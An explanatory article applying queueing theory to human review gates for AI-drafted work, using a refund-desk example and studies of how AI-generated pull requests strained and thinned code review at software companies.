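# Queueing models of human approval gates in AI workflows

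## How a queue forms at an approval gate

An approval gate is a step in a workflow where an AI system's output waits until a person approves it, rejects it or sends it back. Companies put gates before actions that cost money or are hard to undo, such as a payment or a change to shared software. The AI system can usually produce items faster than a person can check them, so items queue for the reviewer much as shoppers queue for a cashier.

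Queueing theory is the branch of probability that studies waiting lines. It uses the rate at which items arrive and the time each one takes to calculate how long items wait and how many get through. Its main results are decades older than AI agents, and Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply them almost unchanged to the checking of AI drafts. They model the reviewers as a single server with a fixed amount of attention. They argue that AI has made drafting easy in coding, customer service and similar work, so the attention available for review now limits how much an organization finishes.

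### One reviewer and a stream of refunds

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to read complaints and draft refunds. An employee must compare each draft with the order and approve it before the shop pays the refund. On average, the agent sends this reviewer 8 drafts an hour, and each takes 6 minutes to review.

The arrival rate, λ, is 8 drafts an hour, and the mean service time is 6 minutes. A reviewer who never ran out of drafts would finish 10 an hour, which is the service rate, μ. Dividing the arrival rate by the service rate gives the utilization, ρ = λ/μ = 0.8, which means that the agent sends 48 minutes of work for every hour the reviewer has. (If c equally fast reviewers shared the queue, the divisor would be cμ.) The waiting time, Wq, runs from when a draft reaches the gate until the reviewer opens it. The time at the gate, W, is the waiting time plus the service time.

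It is easy to miscalculate utilization by dividing by the reviewer's whole working day instead of the hours available for review. Begeman (2026), in *The optimal number of unreviewed PRs is not zero*, an essay on the review of software changes, points out that most reviewers have only a few hours a week for reviewing after their own work is done. Suppose the shop's reviewer answers the phone for half of an eight-hour day and receives 32 drafts that day. Checking them takes 3.2 hours, which is 40% of the working day but 80% of the time available for review. The length of the queue depends on the 80% figure.

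### Little's law

The most general result about such a gate relates the average number of items at the gate (L) to the average arrival rate and the average time an item spends there.

L = λW

Little (1961), in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*, proved the formula under very weak conditions. The three averages must be finite, the process must be stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour does not drift over time, and the average arrival rate over one long record must approach the true rate. Little needed no further assumption about the pattern of arrivals, the spread of service times, the number of reviewers or the order in which they take items.

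*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a shorter proof for a single stretch of time, which shows why the law needs so few assumptions. For example, suppose the refund gate starts and ends an eight-hour day with no drafts, and 64 drafts arrive during the day and spend a combined 32 hours there. Dividing those 32 draft-hours by the 8 hours of the day gives an average of 4 drafts at the gate. Dividing them by the 64 drafts gives an average of half an hour per draft. The arrival rate is 8 drafts an hour, and 8 × ½ = 4. The same total appears in both averages because the time a draft spends at the gate counts toward both the average number there and the average time per draft. For a finished day that starts and ends with an empty desk, the law is exact even without stationarity, so the agent may send most of its drafts before lunch.

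Begeman applies the same calculation to pull requests, which are code changes that a programmer submits for review before they join the shared code. If 9 arrive a day and each stays open for 2 days, 18 are open on average. In practice, the calculation is often more useful in reverse. A manager who counts 18 open items and knows that 9 arrive a day can infer that they stay open for 2 days on average, without timing any of them.

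Little noted in the 1961 paper that the boundary of the system can be chosen, provided that the number, the time and the arrivals all refer to the same system. For drafts that the reviewer has not yet opened, the law becomes Lq = λWq. For drafts under review, it gives an average of λ × (service time) = 0.8, so at a stable gate with one reviewer the utilization is also the share of time the reviewer is busy. A bypass is a route by which some items take effect without human review. If the shop pays refunds under $20 automatically, it has to either leave them out of λ or include them in W as waits of zero. A shop that counts every refund in λ but times only the reviewed ones will overestimate its queue.

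Little's law is an accounting identity and has no term for capacity. It therefore cannot explain why waits rise sharply as reviewers approach their limit, though people often cite it as the reason.

For example, two teams might each receive 9 pull requests a day and keep each one open for an average of 2 days, so both have 18 open. One team is short of reviewers and can clear only 9.5 a day. The other has reviewers to spare, but a rule keeps every change open for two days so that colleagues can comment. If arrivals rise to 9.25 a day, then under the standard model of a single queue with random arrivals, the short-staffed team's average time doubles to 4 days and its open items rise to 37. The other team stays at 2 days and has 18.5 open. Little's law holds for both teams before and after the change (9.25 × 4 = 37, and 9.25 × 2 = 18.5), but nobody could have used it to predict which team would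 slow down. In the 2011 article, Little describes such calculations as belonging to "the measurement business, not the forecasting business".

### The delay curve for one reviewer

A forecast needs a second equation, which describes the queue ahead of a newly arrived draft. The simplest model has one reviewer who takes drafts in order of arrival. Drafts arrive as a Poisson process, meaning that an arrival is equally likely at every moment, whatever has happened before. Service times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Under this distribution, the expected time remaining in a review is the same however long it has already lasted. *Stochastic Models of Manufacturing Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Adan, lists these conditions and also requires the arrival rate λ to be smaller than the service rate μ.

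Random arrivals favour neither busy moments nor quiet ones, so a new draft finds on average what an outside observer would find, namely L drafts at the gate. Each of them needs 1/μ of the reviewer's time on average, and because of the odd property this includes the one already under review. Then the new draft needs its own review. Therefore

W = L/μ + 1/μ

Put λW in place of L, solve for W, and subtract the service time:

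W = (1/μ) / (1 − ρ)

Wq = ρ/(1 − ρ) × 1/μ

The average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) mean service times. Little's law supplied one of the two equations, but μ came in with the other, and with it the steep rise near capacity. For the refund gate, with its 6-minute reviews, the formula gives these values:

| Utilization | Drafts arriving per hour | Mean wait, in service times | Mean wait | Drafts waiting, on average |
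|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 6 min | 0.5 |
| 80% | 8 | 4 | 24 min | 3.2 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 54 min | 8.1 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 19 | 1 h 54 min | 18 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 99 | 9 h 54 min | 98 |

Going from 8 drafts an hour to 9 adds half an hour to the average customer's wait. Going from 9.5 to 9.9 adds eight hours, and the shop gets 0.4 more refunds an hour. Individual waits also vary widely. At 90% utilization, one draft in ten arrives when the reviewer is free and does not wait, while about one in eight waits for more than two hours.

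Begeman gives a software example of the same delay curve. A team can clear 10 pull requests a day, and AI tools raise arrivals from 7 a day to 9.5, an increase of 36%. Time per pull request rises from a third of a day to two days, and the number open rises from about 2 to 19. The delay curve accounts for the increase in time. Begeman introduces the example as an application of Little's law, but that law only converts the time into the number of open pull requests. The figures he labels as time in the queue also include the review itself. The wait before a reviewer starts rises about eightfold, from 0.23 days to 1.9, compared with the sixfold rise in his figures.

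A reviewer with 5% of the day free can still have a two-hour queue, because nobody can save up idle minutes. When the desk is empty at ten o'clock, the reviewer cannot work ahead on refunds that the agent has not drafted yet, and the quiet spell doesn't help if five drafts then arrive within a few minutes of each other. A pile-up shrinks only at the rate of the spare capacity, μ − λ, so the idle time that looks like waste on a timesheet is the only thing at the gate that absorbs irregularity. Suppose 6 extra drafts have collected by chance. At 80% utilization, the reviewer gains on the queue by 2 drafts an hour and clears the extra in about three hours. At 95%, the gain is half a draft an hour and the same pile-up takes twelve hours to clear, during which other pile-ups will add to it. At 99%, it takes sixty hours.

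### Irregular reviews and irregular arrivals

Exponential service times are a convenience, and real reviews need not follow them. What happens with any other distribution can be worked out by the same kind of reasoning, as Virtamo, in *The M/G/1/ queue*, does in a set of lecture notes. (M/G/1 is shorthand for random arrivals, service times of any general distribution, and one server.) A new draft waits first for the reviewer to finish the one in hand, and then for a full review of each draft in the queue. Call the average remaining time of the draft in hand R, counting it as zero when the reviewer is idle. Then Wq = R + Lq × (mean service time), and since Lq = λWq,

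Wq = R / (1 − ρ)

R captures all the variation in review times. Suppose that nine refunds out of ten take 2 minutes to review, and the tenth, a disputed one, takes 42. The mean is still 6 minutes, but disputed refunds take up 70% of the reviewer's busy time. A draft that arrives while the reviewer is busy will therefore most likely arrive during a disputed review. On average, it will wait 15 minutes just for the current review to finish, two and a half times the length of the average review.

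Writing R out in full gives the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which Felix Pollaczek published in 1930 and Aleksandr Khinchine recast two years later:

Wq = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + cs²)/2 × mean service time

Here cs² is the squared coefficient of variation of the service times, which is their variance divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if every review takes equally long. For exponential service times it is 1, and the formula reduces to the delay curve in the table. In the example with the disputed refunds it is 4. At 80% utilization and a mean service time of 6 minutes, the average waits in these three cases are 12, 24 and 60 minutes. The mean service time and utilization are therefore not enough to predict the average wait.

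The formula is exact as long as arrivals are random. For other patterns of arrival, the mathematician John Kingman found an approximation in 1961:

Wq ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (ca² + cs²)/2 × mean service time

The new term, ca², is the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals. It is 1 for random arrivals, lower for regular ones and higher when requests come in bursts. So the wait is the product of a load factor, a variability factor and the mean service time. Bartolucci and Vivo note that the approximation becomes exact as utilization approaches 1, and describe it as reasonably accurate at moderate utilization too. Kingman (1962) also proved, in *On Queues in Heavy Traffic*, that the distribution of the waiting time multiplied by 1 − ρ becomes exponential as ρ approaches 1. Near full utilization, halving the spare capacity therefore roughly doubles both the average wait and the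 long waits.

Because the three factors multiply, high utilization alone does not create a queue. If an agent released one draft every 6 minutes and 4 seconds, and the reviewer took exactly 6 minutes on each, the reviewer would be busy 99% of the day but no draft would wait. At a real refund desk, arrivals and review times vary, and spare capacity absorbs that variation. Shortening reviews reduces the wait in two ways, because service time is one of the three factors and also affects utilization. At 9 random arrivals an hour, with exponential service times, cutting the mean review from 6 minutes to 5 lowers utilization from 90% to 75% and the average wait from 54 minutes to 15.

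### At full capacity and beyond

Suppose the agent now sends 12 drafts an hour to the reviewer, who can clear 10. The formulas no longer apply (the delay curve would give a negative wait). The backlog grows by about 2 drafts an hour, or 16 per eight-hour day, and reaches 320 after twenty working days. A draft that arrives then must wait through 32 hours of reviewing, or four working days. A month later, the wait will be eight days. The queue has no stable average wait, because the wait depends on how long the overload has lasted. The shop still pays out or rejects only 10 refunds an hour, so a faster agent would only add to the backlog.

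At exactly 100% utilization, any irregularity keeps the queue from holding steady, even though arrivals and capacity are equal on average. The reviewer needs every minute to keep up, so time lost in a quiet spell cannot be recovered, and the queue has no tendency to return to a normal length. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore require utilization to be strictly below 1 for a stable queue.

Overload can be hard to see in a company's own records. A reviewer is busy all day whether utilization is 1.05 or 2, so timesheets can't show how severe the overload is. Measuring that requires comparing the work arriving with the reviewing time available. Recorded waits also understate the delay in a growing backlog. Little's proof for a finite period extends to one that ends with items still in the queue, but it counts only the time each item has spent there so far. The newest drafts have barely begun to wait,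 so the recorded average is well below the wait they will eventually have.

### Assumptions behind the formulas

The formulas for Wq describe a steady state, in which arrivals and reviews have continued at the same average rates for long enough that the starting point no longer matters. Few desks meet this condition. If the refund desk starts each eight-hour day empty, its average wait will never reach the 9 hours and 54 minutes in the bottom row of the table. The formulas can also underestimate the wait. If an agent sends 12 drafts an hour for four hours in the morning and 4 an hour in the afternoon, the desk's average utilization is 80%, but the morning runs at 120% and leaves an average of at least 8 drafts waiting at noon.

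They also assume that the reviewer takes drafts first come, first served. Suppose instead that 2 of the 8 drafts an hour are urgent and the reviewer always opens those first, without interrupting a review already under way. With exponential service times, urgent drafts then spend 12 minutes at the gate and ordinary ones 36. The average over all drafts is still 30 minutes, because the rule only moves waiting from one group to the other. If the reviewer chooses by length and takes the quick refunds first, the average falls, and the disputed refunds wait longest.

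The formulas also assume that a reviewer is always present, so they count only reviewing hours. If a desk is open from nine to five, a draft that arrives at 4:30 in the afternoon with a 54-minute wait ahead of it reaches the reviewer at 9:24 the next morning. By then the customer has waited nearly 17 hours.

These models assume that arrivals don't depend on the queue. In practice they may well depend on it, and a long queue could either reduce or increase them. Bartolucci and Vivo mention customers who give up, which shortens the queue, and customers who ask again through a second channel, which lengthens it. Begeman observes that programmers waiting for a review start on another change, which will also need a review.

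Lastly, the model assumes that service time does not depend on load. This is probably the most dangerous assumption to get wrong, because the queue looks better when the assumption fails. Suppose the refund reviewer, facing 9.5 drafts an hour and a two-hour queue, starts to hurry and spends 4 minutes on each draft instead of 6. Utilization falls from 95% to 63%, and the average wait falls from 114 minutes to about 7. The gate is now healthy by every measure in queueing theory, but draft counts and waiting times cannot show whether the reviewer still notices a fraudulent refund in 4 minutes.

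## A software company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests merged into the shared code per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces what followed in the company's records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

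The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Its average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, which implies that the number of active developers also grew by about half.

The reviewers at this company are also developers, and their number grew 1.5 times. This growth did not reduce the review load per person, because it added authors and reviewers in the same proportion. Each reviewer now had about twice as many requests to review. Where engineers review each other's work, meeting a target of twice as many pull requests per engineer also requires each engineer to do twice as much reviewing.

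### What the study can establish

Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after first use, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had not changed. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. If the new target had led everyone to split their work into smaller requests, raising counts by 10% in one month, the subtraction would remove that 10%. By this method, AI use had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 by April 2026, compared with 2.1 in the raw averages.

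The size of that effect is uncertain. Developers chose when to start, and the early starters already opened far more pull requests than the rest. Of the 113 developers the study counts as never using AI, 36 had opened at least one request that the company labelled as AI's work. Two stricter versions of the method, which compare each new user only with people who had not yet started, put the average gain at roughly 14% and 18%. Neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level.

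This uncertainty matters less for the queue, since a reviewer has to deal with a request whether AI or a deadline produced it. A bigger problem is that the comparison group supports only the estimates of output. The figures on who reviewed what are one company's monthly totals, with no other company to compare them to, and He and colleagues present them as descriptive. It's reasonable to infer that the heavier load caused thinner review, but that inference is based only on the order of events.

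### Twice the load on the delay curve

Calculating utilization from requests per reviewer also requires the minutes a review takes and the hours each reviewer has for it, and the company's records contain neither. The table therefore uses an assumed starting utilization and shows how delay changes when the load rises by a factor of 3.1/1.5, or about 2.07. Each reviewer is modeled as a separate queue with random arrivals and exponential service times.

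| Utilization before | Utilization after | Mean wait before, in service times | Mean wait after, in service times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 83% | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| 45% | 93% | 0.8 | 13 |
| 48% | 99% | 0.9 | 124 |
| 50% | 103% | 1.0 | grows without limit |

Reviewers who were busy for 45% of their reviewing time in early 2025 would not have seemed like a bottleneck. A year later, the average wait for their reviews would be 16 times as long. If they had started above about 48%, the queue would have no steady state.

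The table may understate the load on reviewers, because it doesn't account for the size of requests. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If the time for a careful review grew in proportion, the work per reviewer rose to 3.6 times its earlier level, and any reviewer who started above 28% utilization would have been overloaded.

The recorded delays look quite different. He and colleagues track cycle time, which runs from a developer's first commit (a saved set of changes) until the request is merged or closed. They report the 90th percentile, the time that only the slowest tenth of requests exceed. For all merged requests, it rose through 2025 to a peak near 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. For requests with a human reviewer's written comment, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114, then fell to around 73 in 2026.

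Cycle time includes time spent writing the code, so a short wait for review could have grown many times over without changing these totals much. But delays fell in early 2026 while the number of requests was still rising. On the delay curve, a higher load never shortens the wait, so something other than the number of requests must have changed.

### Where the excess went

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. People approved about half of all requests without writing anything. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

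For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, so these percentages are easier to follow as counts. If the shares refer to the same months as the totals, the pull requests divide up as follows.

| Treatment | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth | Growth per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| A person approved silently | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |
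| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 | 9 times | – |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times | 2.1 times |

The number of commented reviews per reviewer hardly rose. He and colleagues also counted them directly and found that the median reviewer wrote about three a month throughout, while that reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. They say each reviewer "handled" about twice as many requests. This overstates the change a little, because nearly a third of the requests never reached a person, and the number each reviewer looked at rose by a factor of about 1.6.

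Suppose a review with comments takes 30 minutes and a silent approval takes 3. The reviewing work per person would then have risen by a factor of only 1.2. A reviewer who started at 45% utilization would have ended at 54% instead of 93%, and the average wait would have gone from 0.8 service times to 1.2. Other invented times give a similar result, as long as a silent approval is much quicker than a commented review.

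So the delay curve still applied at this company, but two of its inputs changed. Silent approval shortened the average service time, and the bypass lowered the rate at which requests reached a person. Part of the bypass was deliberate, since late in the period the company began sending some requests through AI review and automatic approval.

The records don't show why reviewers commented less. A reviewer with a long queue has good reason to check each item less closely, but an AI reviewer might already have made the obvious comments, or the code might have needed fewer. A reviewer can also read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

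The bypass also made the company's overall figures misleading. Requests that skipped careful review were fast, and as their share grew, the overall time fell as if the queue had recovered. The time for requests with human comments was 73 hours, still above the 63 hours from before the rise in volume, even though a much smaller share of requests now received such comments.

### Which part of the cycle grew

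He and colleagues split cycle time into three phases. The first is coding. The second, pickup, runs from the opening of the pull request until the first human review or comment, and the third runs from then until the request is merged or closed. Pickup is the closest match to the waiting time Wq. The third phase is much longer than the service time because it includes the author's replies, the reviewer's absences between rounds, and any delay before someone merges the change.

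They then compared AI-authored requests with the same author's other requests from that month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, coding took about 3% less time for the AI-authored requests, but pickup took 15% longer, the final phase 20% longer, and the whole cycle 22% longer. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on the AI-authored requests but did not send them through more rounds of revision.

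The comparison cannot really support He and colleagues' interpretation of the 20% as the bottleneck one would expect when AI speeds up writing and review capacity stays fixed. In a first-come, first-served queue, congestion delays every request that arrives in a given month, whoever wrote it, so comparing requests within the month removes the effect of congestion. The remaining difference is in how reviewers treat the two kinds of request. The longer pickup suggests that reviewers tend to open AI-authored requests later, and the longer final phase suggests that they or the authors take more time over them. The history of the queue is better evidence of congestion, because delays rose along with volume until work began to bypass the queue.

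### Merge and revert rates

The coarse measures of quality hardly changed, even though half the requests got a silent approval and a third got no human review. The share of requests that the company eventually merged drifted down from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which are requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of the total. By April 2026, AI users were opening about 1.4 times as many reverts as before, but 1.8 times as many requests overall.

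He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-authored changes after merging them. In the seven days after a merge, the developer was more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code, but also more likely to open a request for a new feature. The difference between the two was 0.3 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so there was no sign that these developers were doing more repairs in particular rather than more work in general.

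The results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality because it records the reviewers' own decisions, so approving everything unread would raise it. A revert requires somebody to notice the fault, and fewer people were now reading the code. The test of follow-up fixes compares AI-authored requests with others from the same months, when thinner review applied to both, so it is weak evidence about the effects of thinner review. None of the measures covers outages, or code that works today but will be hard to change in two years.

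### How long a busy queue takes to settle

Even if the company had kept every request in the full review, a few months of data might not have matched the table, because a nearly full queue approaches its long-run average very slowly.

At 93% utilization, arrivals and completions almost cancel. The length of the queue wanders up and down much like the running score in a coin-tossing game, and such a score typically needs about n² tosses to get n away from where it started. The distance the queue has to cover is on the order of 1/(1 − ρ), so the time it needs grows with 1/(1 − ρ)². In the standard model with one reviewer, the remaining gap between the expected queue and its long-run average eventually shrinks by about 63% every

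1/(1 − √ρ)² service times.

That is 9 service times at 45% utilization and about 790 at 93%.

A reviewer who spends an hour a day on half-hour reviews has time for 130 reviews in a 13-week quarter. If utilization jumped from 45% to 93% on the first day, the expected wait would have risen about two-thirds of the way to the formula's value of 13 service times by the last day, and its average over the quarter would be about half that value. Overload is just as hard to recognize at this scale, because at 103% utilization arrivals exceed capacity by only about four requests a quarter, far fewer than chance alone can add or remove.

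The company's load rose over ten months, so any queue would have stayed below the formula's prediction throughout. This lag can explain why delays grew less than the table suggests, but not why they fell in 2026, because a queue that lags behind a rising load still grows.

### Reviewers with other work to do

The delay curve applies to a reviewer who is always available. Developers review between meetings and their own coding, so requests may wait mostly because nobody is looking at them, or because the reviewer prefers to do something else first. If so, a measured wait is weak evidence of the reviewer's utilization.

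A standard model also covers reviewers who leave the queue for other work. Suppose a reviewer clears the queue, turns to other work for four hours, and then looks again, leaving for another four hours if nothing has arrived. With random arrivals, the average wait is the wait from the delay curve plus half the length of an absence, which is two hours here. If reviews take half an hour, the queueing part of the wait averages about 25 minutes at 45% utilization and about 6 hours and 40 minutes at 93%. Adding the two hours brings the totals to about 2 hours 25 minutes and 8 hours 40 minutes. The total wait becomes only 3.6 times as long while the queueing part grows 16-fold, because the reviewer's absence accounts for most of the wait at the lighter load.

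The model underestimates waits for some reviewers because it assumes that the reviewer always works until the queue is empty. If a reviewer stops after an hour each day, a wait of 13 half-hour reviews lasts between six and seven working days. When reviewing time is fixed like this, the reviewer's absence multiplies the wait instead of just adding to it.

Waiting times also depend on which requests reviewers take first. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish trade-press report, cites data from LinearB, an engineering-management software company, on 2.7 million pull requests. Those from AI agents waited more than five times as long for review as the others. A single first-come queue couldn't produce such a gap, because both kinds would wait behind the same backlog. One reason the report gives is that an agent's change may have no clear owner to see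 it through review. LinearB sells a product meant to fix this, so its figures deserve some caution.

The difference is reversed on public GitHub, where the median agent-authored pull request merged sooner than the median human-authored one in every month studied in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Agents' requests were also more likely to merge without any review, though that gap was narrowing. A request that skips review doesn't wait for a reviewer, so the same kind of change can merge slowly at one company and quickly on a public project for reasons unrelated to how busy the reviewers are.

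The objection is right that a two-day wait does not prove high utilization. It explains changes in waits less well, because absences and priorities would have to change at the same time as the load. They may, since developers who are writing twice as many changes might well look at other people's changes less often.

### Companies that kept more of the queue

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied AI adoption at more than 700 software companies, using data from Jellyfish, a firm that analyses how engineering teams work. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they dated each company's adoption from measured AI use and GitHub activity, then compared changes across companies that adopted at different times. The design is similar to that of He and colleagues, but compares companies instead of developers.

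TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that after companies adopted coding agents, pull requests rose 23% and the average time to review and merge one rose 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48. By Little's law, if 1.23 times as many requests arrive and each spends 1.49 times as long at the gate, about 1.83 times as many will be open at once.

The delay curve can match these numbers. The share of employees who review code rose 14%, and total employment did not change significantly, so the load per reviewer rose about 8%. With one reviewer and an unchanged average service time, an 8% increase lengthens the time at the gate by 49% if utilization rises from 81% to 87%. These levels are believable, but the match is weak evidence because the starting utilization can be chosen freely, and some value will nearly always fit a single observed ratio.

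The fit also implies an average service time of about 1.4 days, which is plausible only if it includes the time reviewers spend on other work. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) adds that reviewers wrote 35% more comments per request and sent back nearly twice the share of requests for corrections. Corrected requests have to be reviewed again, so the reviewers' workload rose by more than the number of requests did.

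Still, AI reviewers took part in only 10.8% of pull requests across Chen and Stratton's sample, compared with 84% at the company that He and colleagues studied. In Chen and Stratton's sample, most of the extra work stayed with people, and a 23% rise in requests came with a 49% rise in average time. At the company, where the excess could leave the human queue, volume tripled and the 90th-percentile cycle time of carefully reviewed requests ended up about 16% higher. The two studies measure time differently, so their numbers are not comparable in detail, but the difference is in the direction queueing theory would predict.

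Both responses can occur together. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites an analysis of 22,000 developers by Faros AI, another analytics vendor, which compared each organization's periods of lowest and highest AI use. Median time in review was 441.5% longer in the period of highest use, and 31.3% more pull requests merged without any review.

Adopting AI does not always lengthen reviews. When Jellyfish presented an earlier version of Chen and Stratton's paper, covering 500 companies, it said that pull requests in its own data were moving faster and cycle times were shrinking. The later 49% increase came after the arrival of agents that write and submit code on their own. Tools that only help a person type may not add enough requests to slow reviews.

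### After the merge

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the rate at which companies completed whole features, and TechRadar quotes their conclusion that "code review becomes the bottleneck". Longer waits alone can't explain why output stayed flat while pull requests rose 23%. A stable queue delays items without losing any, so if reviews take three and a half days longer, each feature arrives a few days later, but the delay doesn't change the number finished per month. Reviewing and corrections may also take up time that developers would have spent on features, more requests may never merge, each request may contribute less, or the work may get stuck at a later stage.

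In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several of these stages. They matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar users from the same week a year earlier. Together, three generations of tools increased commits by 180% but increased releases, the finished versions that users can install, by only 30%. They attribute the difference to the need for people to review the changes and launch the product. They did not measure how long requests waited or how many reviewers there were.

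The two percentages do not cover the same tools. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that there is no estimate of the effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because they cannot release software. Without those agents, commits rise by 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases, so each release has about 1.8 times as many commits. A release can contain any number of changes, so developers could be shipping all the additional code in bigger batches. Quartz (2026) points out that some of the code may instead reach users weeks or months later.

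*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a blog review that shares the working paper's title, restates the argument as Amdahl's law, the computing rule that speeding up one stage of a job saves at most the time that stage used to take. Unlike a queueing model, Amdahl's law does not account for waiting, so under it faster writing would leave review time unchanged. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took 49% longer. Queueing could explain the increase, but so could changes that are harder to review.

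One objection to this is that the real constraint lies beyond the reviewers. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* lists product decisions, testing, compliance and release processes among the things that have always held software back. It cites data from CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code automatically, showing heavy activity on the branches where developers prepare changes but flat or declining throughput on the main branch. The data fit a constraint at the approval gate at least as well, because changes reach the main branch when somebody merges them. If the hold-up came only after merging, the main branch would be busy too.

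LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) supports the objection better. An organization could rank in the top 30% with a pickup time of up to 4 hours, a review time of up to 14 hours, and a deploy time (the time to put changes into use) of up to 106 hours. If deployment takes days even at well-run companies, review may be a small part of the total time.

Much of that time may come from batching. If a company releases every Friday and changes merge evenly through the week, the average change waits three and a half days for its release. Doubling the number of merges doubles the batch size but, unlike at an approval gate, doesn't change the average wait.

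Faster review also gets changes to users sooner when they ship in weekly batches. Most changes that merge a day earlier still go out on the same Friday, but about one in seven catches the previous release and reaches users a week sooner, so the average saving is still one day. The exception is a release that needs work for every change in it, such as manual testing. The testers are then servers with their own queue, and requests that pass review faster will wait for the testers instead. He and colleagues had no release records, so they could not tell whether this was happening at the company with the mandate.

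## Cheaper tasks, longer queues: what cost per task leaves out

Companies often judge an AI workflow by its cost per task, which can hold steady or even fall while the queue gets much worse. Suppose the refund reviewer earns $60 an hour and spends an average of 6 minutes on each draft. Review costs $6 a draft whether 5 or 9.5 drafts arrive an hour, but the average wait rises from 6 minutes at the lower rate to 114 minutes at the higher one.

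Some accountants would spread the whole wage over the drafts, since the shop pays for idle minutes too. Each draft then costs $12 at 5 an hour and $6.32 at 9.5, so the desk with the two-hour queue looks almost twice as efficient as the desk with the six-minute queue.

Both methods also leave out the delay that each draft causes to the others. The delay curve implies that an extra draft arriving at the quieter desk at a random moment adds 18 minutes of waiting on average, 6 for itself and 12 for the drafts behind it. At the busier desk it adds about 40 hours, of which its own wait is less than two. The reviewer spends 6 minutes on it at either desk. If an hour's delay to one refund costs the shop just 15 cents, the delay from the extra draft at the busier desk costs as much as its review.

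### What a per-task account records

Good per-task accounts include more than a wage. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's comparison of AI models with human experts on professional tasks, adds the time an expert needs to review the model's draft, and the time to do the task by hand if the draft is not good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the figures for GPT-5. An expert takes 404 minutes to do the average task by hand. The model drafts it about ninety times faster, in about 4.5 minutes, but reviewing the draft takes 109 minutes, and graders preferred the draft to an expert's own work only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% by hand, the overall speedup is 1.12 times.

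*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that a cheaper AI run can raise the total cost of a workflow if it causes more rework. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) logs how long the expert was active in each exchange with the AI and how long they waited for its response. The delay that matters at an approval gate is instead how long the finished draft waits for the expert.

Lijo argues for also counting the errors people miss. He compares two analysts who get the same AI draft of a brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks it, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in 6. The second analyst is faster, but somebody will have to deal with the two wrong figures later. Lijo therefore calculates a break-even time per error. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it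 saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

Even this account considers only the average time per task, but the wait in a queue also depends on how much that time varies. Suppose the task takes exactly an hour by hand, and each error takes the same person exactly 600 minutes to fix. With the tool, the average task still takes 60 minutes, 42 for the task and 18 for its share of the errors. By Lijo's account, the two ways of working are equal. But the squared coefficient of variation of the time per task rises from 0 to 2.9, so by the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula the average wait is almost four times as long. At 80% utilization, it rises from 2 hours to nearly 8.

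A company that records the service time of each task can calculate the average and spread of those times. It cannot calculate utilization from them, because utilization also depends on the arrival rate and the reviewing hours available, which are not properties of any one task. Adding timestamps would show how long each item waited at that week's load, but not how long items would wait if the load rose by a tenth.

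### Saturation and collapse

The overloaded refund desk, which received 12 drafts an hour and cleared 10, is an example of saturation, where output stops rising but does not fall. A gate where approvals lose value with age can instead collapse, meaning that useful output falls as arrivals rise.

Suppose an AI agent drafts price offers that expire an hour after it writes them. They arrive steadily at 12 an hour, and one person reviews 10 an hour in order of arrival. After t hours, the reviewer has finished 10t offers and opens one that arrived at hour 10t/12, so that offer is t/6 hours old. After three hours, the offer being opened is half an hour old. After six hours, every offer expires before the reviewer opens it. Each approval still costs $6 but no longer has any value.

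This desk produces about 60 useful approvals over an eight-hour day. At 10 offers an hour it would produce 80. At 15 it would produce 30, and at 24 only 17, because the queue would reach the one-hour mark sooner. If the backlog carries over to the next day, the desk produces no useful approvals that day.

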